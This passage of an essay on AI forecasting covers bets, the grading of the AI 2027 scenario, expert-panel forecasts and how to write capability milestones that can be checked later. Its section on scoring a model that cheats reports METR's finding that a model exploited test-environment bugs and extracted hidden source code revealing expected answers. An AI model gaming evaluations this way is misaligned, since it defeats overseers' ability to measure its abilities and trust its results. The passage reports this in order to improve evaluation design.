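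Christiano had written in 2022 that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. Recording this in advance made it harder for him to dismiss the result later. But he also warned that the bet would do little to settle some deeper questions, such as the nature of intelligence or whether progress is continuous in areas where many people are working. The two bettors had chosen the IMO because they could not find a better question on which their forecasts differed. After the market resolved, one reader said they had "lost track" of the views behind the disagreement.

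### Grading *AI 2027*

Most bets concern a single event, but in April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published an entire scenario. *AI 2027* describes month by month how AI might automate its own development. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague statements are more likely to be true, but a detailed story supplies specific hypotheses, even if that story is unlikely.

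*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) compares the AI 2027 scenario with what happened. It estimates a pace of progress for each numerical prediction, where 100% means exactly as fast as the scenario and 50% means half as fast. Combining these estimates by category gives a pace of about 65%.

The headline figure depends on how the authors combined the predictions. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred to combine them by category because seven of the 15 were about computing power, which they considered less informative about AI's progress. That reason is sensible, and the choice lowered their own score, but they would have had a stronger case if they had chosen the method before seeing the data.

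Some individual results differed greatly from the average. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, ahead of the predicted $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, the best score reached only 74.5% by mid-2025, while in the scenario it rose from 72% to 85%.

Progress on the time horizon, the length of coding task that AI can complete 80% of the time, received two grades. It was 104% as fast as a central path in the forecasters' 2025 model, but only 66% as fast as the graph they originally published, which contained an error. The corrected path is a reasonable choice for testing the model. But a reader who relied on the graph in 2025 would have expected faster progress than occurred, so the forecast as originally published supports the lower figure.

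The score for how much AI speeds up AI research was also misleadingly low, at 17%. The forecasters had since decided that they had overestimated this effect in early 2025, but they still measured progress from their original estimate. If the true speed-up rose from 5% to 20%, but they had believed that it started at 15%, they would record a gain of five percentage points instead of 15. One of them explained in a reply on the blog Second Thoughts that the score mainly reflects their revised view of early 2025. Keeping the old estimate lowered their score, unlike Kurzweil's reading of "embedded" as "carried", which raised his.

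They graded the descriptive predictions more generously and judged most of them to be on pace. They admitted that one passage, about how companies train models to follow written rules, was an easy prediction because it was already true when they published it.

By August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) put the pace at 70–90%, or about 75%. The list of predictions had also changed, so this doesn't necessarily mean that AI had begun to catch up with the scenario. The new list left out the benchmark forecasts for mid-2025, which included the SWE-bench miss, and the computing forecasts for late 2025, most of which had been on pace. Measuring the change properly would require grading the same list on both dates.

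Their biggest numerical error was about how much the public cares about AI. The survey they had chosen showed no increase. They thought AI had plainly become more prominent, and wondered whether they should have picked a better measure. They may be right, but people usually think this about measures that went against them. They also judged the scenario's account of mid-2026 more of a miss, since China had not consolidated its AI projects as described.

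Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, revises his forecasts based on how fast AI is progressing relative to the scenario. At 75% of the scenario's pace, AI would be able to replace a leading company's human programmers by mid-2027, and at 60% by early 2028. This assumes that the relative pace will stay constant, even though the scenario's later stages depend on AI accelerating its own development.

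### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that most of the panel's forecasts fall far short of what the heads of AI companies predict. The experts also disagreed widely, and differences between them made up about half of the variation in their forecasts. Each expert's own uncertainty made up the rest.

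In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert substantially underestimated progress, as experts had on three earlier benchmarks.

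A reader pointed out that the score came from only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones, so GPT-5.2 added two to the problems that at least one AI could solve. Luck matters with so few problems. A model that solves 14% of similar problems on average would solve at least five out of 15 about one time in twenty. The question also counts the highest score on any set, so each new model and set of problems is another chance for a lucky result. The experts were probably still too cautious, but "five years early" exaggerates their error.

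AI progress nearly overtook experts' forecasts again in spring 2026. The median expert expected the 80% time horizon on METR's tests to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

Forecasters also sometimes overestimate progress. Respondents to a separate survey about 2025 expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* also explains why even an accurate benchmark forecast may be little help in predicting when human-level AI will arrive. Two people can expect the same scores but disagree about the date because one thinks the benchmarks measure less of what matters.

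The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked its panel to predict whether most panelists will come to agree that AGI exists. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. Under the definition panelists are supposed to apply, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

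If the panel reaches agreement, the median expert expects it in 2050. News reports could easily omit this condition. Allowing for the 20% chance of no agreement this century, the overall probability reaches 50% in about 2057, based on a rough interpolation from the published quartiles.

A vote avoids having to test every occupation, and it is harder for one person to manipulate than Anthony's choice of two experts. But the panel's membership will change over the decades, and so may its members' idea of AGI. Even FRI's own post is inconsistent. Its main definition requires AI to beat the 90th percentile in every non-physical occupation, while a footnote describes the standard as beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

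Summaries of the panel's answers can cause disputes too. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), by Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, objected to FRI's report that the median superforecaster expects AI to beat the best human forecasters on a benchmark by 2028. Good Judgment argued that the full report gave a very different impression from the summary. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but the risk of a misleading summary is real, since most people will read only the summary.

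### Unmet for incidental reasons, or met too easily

A criterion can go unmet for reasons that have little to do with AI's abilities. The original IMO challenge required developers to release their AI publicly before the contest. Yudkowsky called this a "foolish little real-world obstacle" in 2021 and based his forecast on technical capability instead. With that condition, he would have lost the bet in July 2025, because both successful models were unreleased experiments. *Montezuma's Revenge* may be a similar obstacle, but confirming this would require testing a current model on it.

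Conversely, an AI can meet a criterion without having the ability the criterion was meant to indicate. Before the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* (2025) distinguished results that might generate hype from those that would reveal something new. Afterwards, Epoch AI judged that the five problems AI solved were no harder than ones it could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. With a slightly different set of problems, the same models might have missed gold.

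In 2022, Christiano had anticipated that a machine might win gold in a lucky year by solving only the easier problems, although a student who wins gold can usually also handle the hardest ones. A former medallist replied that a specialised program might have solved five of the six problems in the 2015 contest with far less ability than the remaining one required. The actual winners were general language models, which Christiano had thought very unlikely to solve the hardest kind of combinatorics problem, so their success was still more impressive than a win by the specialised program he had worried about.

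Guarding against one of these problems can make the other worse. Anthony's "unified" requirement stops a developer from combining four narrow programs, but a capable system could fail on that requirement alone. Marcus and Brundage's feasibility clause stops a lack of commercial interest from deciding their bet, but it could also lead the judges to credit AI with something no system has done.

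## How to write a capability milestone that can be checked later

Psychologists and medical researchers could choose what counted as a success after seeing their data, a problem similar to the one forecasters and bettors try to solve with resolution criteria. Both fields have since asked researchers to define success in advance, and their experience gives some idea of how much difference this makes.

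### Evidence from psychology and medicine

Most journals decide whether to publish a study after seeing its results. For a registered report, the journal reviews the hypothesis and methods before the researchers collect data, and promises to publish the results, whatever they are, if the researchers follow the plan. Scheel and colleagues (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers, looking only at the first hypothesis in each. The results supported that hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

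Some of this gap probably has other causes. O’Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, points out that Scheel and colleagues did not match the two samples by journal or topic. Registered reports may also include unusually many replications, since *Registered Reports*, an article recommending the format, presents it as a partial solution to the lack of incentives for repeating earlier studies. Replications often fail. In *Estimating the reproducibility*, researchers repeated 100 published psychology studies, and 36% of the replications gave significant results, compared with 97% of the originals. Researchers may also choose the format for ideas they doubt, since they can publish whatever the result.

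O'Mahony made a closer comparison, pairing each of 170 registered reports with two ordinary papers from the same journal and period, on as similar a topic as possible. On average, the data fully or partly supported 78% of the hypotheses in an ordinary paper and 46% of those in a registered report. The gap is 32 percentage points instead of 52. O'Mahony also counted every hypothesis, not just the first, so the matching may not be the only reason the gap is smaller.

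The evidence from medicine is more striking but harder to interpret. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the same American institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published later, only 2 (8%) did. All of the later trials had publicly registered their main outcome before publication, and none of the earlier ones had. Seven of the earlier papers never specified a main outcome.

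Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the drop. Ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a treatment to show an additional benefit, and the institute had become more involved in designing the trials. Their list of trials also raises two further doubts:

- Thirteen of the 25 later trials received their first funding before the 1997 law that created the registry, so some researchers probably registered after their trial had begun.
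- About half of the earlier trials used an intermediate measure as their main outcome, such as blood pressure or the width of an artery, compared with only four of the later ones. A drug may improve these measures without preventing deaths or heart attacks.

But the choice of outcome does not seem to explain the drop. Among trials that counted deaths or illness, 7 of the 14 earlier ones found a benefit, but only 1 of the 21 later ones did.

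In 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment had a significant positive effect on a measure of heart health that the researchers had not declared as their main outcome. If they had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards, they could have claimed success in about half of the trials. An AI company that tests a new model on many benchmarks can similarly put the best score in the headline.

Committing in advance does not help much if the commitment is vague. O'Mahony found that hypotheses were no easier to identify in registered reports than in ordinary papers. O'Mahony also cites a study of preregistered plans in which readers' agreement on the number of hypotheses in a plan was as low as 14%.

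### The clarity test

The decision analyst Ronald Howard proposed a way to detect vague wording in advance. His test uses an imaginary clairvoyant who can read every future newspaper and measuring instrument but has no judgement of her own. An event is clearly defined if she could say whether it happened without asking what the words meant.

The US Department of Energy's *Guideline 1.2-- Clarity Test* (1998) gives an example. "Number of people receiving excessive exposure" fails the test because even a clairvoyant would have to ask what "excessive" and "exposure" mean. A measure that passes is the number of people who receive a whole-body radiation dose above 200 rem.

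The milestone "AI can do a junior analyst's job" is clearly too vague to check. A clairvoyant who knew everything that any AI system had ever produced, and what every manager thought of it, would still have to ask which system, which analysts, which parts of the job and how often it had to succeed. She would also be unable to settle the feasibility clause in Marcus and Brundage's bet, which covers tests that nobody has run.

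A milestone can pass the clarity test and still not be worth using. The Energy Department's example does not show that 200 rem is the right limit, and a Metaculus question can be fairly clear and still depend on an old video game. But clear wording makes a failure harder to explain away. Tetlock (2014) argues in *Forecasting Tournaments* that pressure on the losers to reconsider builds faster in a tournament that requires transparent claims than in the real world, which offers "lots of rhetorical cover" for failed forecasts.

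### What to settle before the test

A milestone should identify the exact version of the model, its harness and any help the model gets from people. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored either 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness.

The choice of tasks matters just as much. Hernández-Orallo describes the usual measure of performance as a weighted average:

Φ(π, M, p) = Σ p(μ) × E[R(π, μ)]

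Here π is the system, M is the set of possible tasks and μ is one of them. R is the system's score on μ, E is the expected value, and p is the probability of choosing μ. Hernández-Orallo warns that researchers who choose the test problems for their own method can bias p so much that they measure the method's best case. To avoid this, someone else should draw the tasks at random from real work, so that common tasks carry more weight than rare ones. An average can still hide complete failure on one kind of task, so a milestone for a job with several essential duties may also need a minimum score for each.

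Someone outside the company should keep the tasks secret, because a developer could otherwise train a model on the answers. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer may be able to see the tasks during the first test, so the second test will need new ones.

People should attempt the same kinds of task, with the same tools and time limits, before anyone sets the threshold. If junior analysts succeed at 95% of the tasks, a system that succeeds at 80% is noticeably worse at the job, but if they succeed at only 60%, a system has to do better than the people employers hire to meet an 80% threshold.

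The number of attempts allowed can greatly change a score. Suppose a system has a 50% chance of completing any task each time it tries. It will score about 50% with one attempt per task, but about 97% if testers give it five independent attempts and count the best. Counting the best attempt may be fair for a program whose output a computer can check automatically, since the user can keep the version that works. For an analyst's report, though, somebody would have to read all five versions and recognise the good one. A limit on cost matters too, because a company with a large budget can buy many more attempts than an ordinary customer.

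### Scoring a model that cheats

When METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended heavily on the rule for cheating. The time horizon here is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, at which the model succeeds 50% of the time. METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. Sol did this more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

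METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. If cheating counts as failure, a model gets no credit for tasks it might have been able to do honestly. If it counts as success, the result partly measures skill at finding loopholes. When METR discarded the cheating attempts instead, it lost its data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the interval is so wide.

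The choice of rule also affects how Sol ranks against its competitors. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. METR normally counted cheating as failure, so a milestone that used the same rule would have had a definite answer. If the milestone had not mentioned cheating, Sol's supporters and critics could each have chosen the figure they preferred.

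A written rule on cheating applies only to the cheating that testers detect. METR believes that the harness's prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often models cheat. A milestone should therefore specify the instructions, including what the system may not do, and require testers to keep full records of its attempts.

This evaluation also shows why a milestone should specify who controls publication. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR says their review did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Whoever judges a milestone should be free to publish the verdict without the developer's approval, even if some technical details have to stay confidential.

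### A worked example: the junior analyst

The table turns "AI can do a junior analyst's job" into a milestone. All the figures except the 200 tasks and the required success rate of 80% are illustrative.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| System and harness | One named version of a model, with a fixed prompt, a spreadsheet program and a web browser. No human help once a task begins. |
| Tasks | 200 tasks, drawn at random from work that junior analysts at 50 financial firms did in 2026, four from each firm. An outside body keeps them secret. |
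| Human baseline | Forty junior analysts try a separate sample of tasks, drawn in the same way, before the threshold becomes final. |
| Threshold | A success rate above 80%. The lower end of the 95% Wilson interval must exceed 80%. |
| Attempts and cost | One attempt per task, costing no more than $50. Each developer may take the test once. |
| Cheating | Any attempt that uses a forbidden method counts as a failure. |
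| Date | The test must be complete by the end of 31 December 2028. If nobody runs it, the verdict is "not tested". |
| Judge | Two senior analysts with no financial interest in the result grade each piece of work, without knowing whether a person or a machine produced it. A third settles disagreements. |
| Faulty tasks | Reviewers who have not seen the system's results decide which tasks to remove. The judges then apply the same threshold to the rest. |
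| Conclusion | The system can complete written tasks of this kind at this cost. The result does not show that it can replace a junior analyst. |

The last row is there because 200 separate tasks leave out much of the job. A junior analyst also has to learn how a particular firm works, notice when a manager has asked the wrong question, and remember what a client said three months earlier. Writing the conclusion in advance limits what the developer can claim if the system passes, and commits sceptics to accepting that conclusion.

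The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate the uncertainty in a proportion. If a system succeeds at a proportion p of n tasks, the lower end of the 95% interval is

(p + z²/2n − z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96.

A system that completes 172 of the 200 tasks has a success rate of 86%, with an interval from 80.5% to 90.1%, so it meets the milestone. A system that completes 166 has a success rate of 83%, with an interval from 77.2% to 87.6%, so it does not. Its developer could truthfully announce a score above 80%, but its underlying success rate might well be lower. If the milestone had been written as just "80%", people could reasonably have disagreed about whether the second system met it.

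A simpler calculation gives the pass mark. A system with a true success rate of exactly 80% would complete 160 of the 200 tasks on average, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.8 × 0.2), or about 5.7. The lower end of the Wilson interval exceeds 80% only if the score is more than 1.96 standard deviations above 160. That threshold is about 171.1, so the pass mark is 172.

This rule makes lucky passes rare, but it also fails some systems that are above the threshold. A system whose true rate is exactly 80% would pass only about 2% of the time, but one whose true rate is 85% would fail about 60% of the time. A larger test would reduce these failures. With 1,000 tasks, the pass mark would be 825, and a system with a true rate of 85% would pass about 99% of the time. Developers who believe they have met the milestone would therefore want a larger test, whereas Microsoft's definition of parity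 in translation made a small test an advantage.

Without the limit of one test per developer, a company could keep taking tests until it passed one by luck. If a system with a true success rate of 80% took ten tests, each with new tasks, it would have about one chance in six of passing at least one. The same problem arises when several developers take one test each, so the judges should publish every result, including failures.

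The interval covers only the luck of which tasks the system got. It treats the 200 tasks as independent, but four tasks from the same firm are likely to be similar, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger. It also doesn't correct for unrepresentative firms or mistakes in the tasks.

### When the test is faulty

Mistakes in the tasks are common enough that a milestone should include a rule for handling them. Auditors have found faults in the coding benchmarks SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, and in FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Such faults can make a score too low, if the marking scheme rejects correct work, or too high, if it accepts wrong answers.

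In the analyst example, even a few bad tasks could reverse the verdict. If reviewers remove ten of the 200 tasks, the same threshold requires 163 successes out of 190. The system that failed with 166 successes would now pass if all ten bad tasks were among its failures, because it would still have 166. The system that passed with 172 would now fail if it had received credit for all ten, because its score would fall to 162.

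Once the results are known, the developer has a reason to look for faults in the tasks its system failed, and a critic has a reason to look for them in the tasks it passed. So the reviewers in the example must not know how the system did, and they should examine all 200 tasks, not just those that somebody has complained about.

A milestone also needs a limit on bad tasks, beyond which the judges cancel the test instead of repairing it. Ten bad tasks out of 200 may be tolerable, but if there were 60, the remaining 140 might no longer represent the job. The judges should then declare the test invalid and call for a new one. METR did something similar with GPT-5.6 Sol, relying on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. That was sensible, but the people who write a milestone could specify such a fallback in advance.

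### Fixed targets get optimised for and go out of date

One objection to fixing a milestone in advance is that developers will optimise for it. A company that knows the test consists of written tasks from financial firms can train its model on thousands of similar ones, and the model may pass without being much better at anything else. Keeping the tasks secret helps only a little, because the company can produce its own imitations. The training may not matter much here, since a system that became good at financial analysis through practice is still good at it. It does matter if people treat the result as evidence of a more general ability.

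The best protection is to set several milestones at once, including some that are hard to practise for. Alongside the junior analyst test, a second test could use tasks from an occupation that the judges announce only after the developer has submitted its system. A third could measure whether firms that use the system for six months have to correct its work more often than their analysts' work. A model that passed only the original test would then look much less impressive than one that passed all three.

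Setting several milestones also raises the problem that Kaplan and Irvin found in the heart trials, because a company could announce the one it met and not mention the others. If five independent tests each have a 2% chance of a lucky pass, the chance of at least one lucky pass is about 10%. Whoever sets the milestones should therefore say in advance which one is the main one, or how many a system has to meet, and publish all the results together. Testers can still report abilities that the milestones don't cover, as long as they label these findings as unplanned.

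The other objection is that milestones go out of date as prices change, software goes out of use and tasks leak. The people who write a milestone can allow for this by setting rules for revision at the start. For example, they might replace a third of the tasks each January, before anyone has tested that year's systems. Each new version should have its own name, and testers should run systems on both the old and new versions for at least a year, so that readers can see whether a change in scores comes from the systems or from the revision.

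Revision can also make a milestone harder to meet without anyone intending it. If AI takes over the routine parts of the analyst's job, human analysts will be left with the work that AI does badly. Fresh tasks drawn each year from what junior analysts still do would then get harder for machines, and AI might never pass even if it had taken over most of the job as it was in 2026. This would build the AI effect into the test. Keeping two milestones could avoid this, one with tasks that reflect the job as it was in 2026 and one that follows the job as it changes. A system that passed only the 2026 version would have met the original milestone, even if no firm still employed people to do that work.
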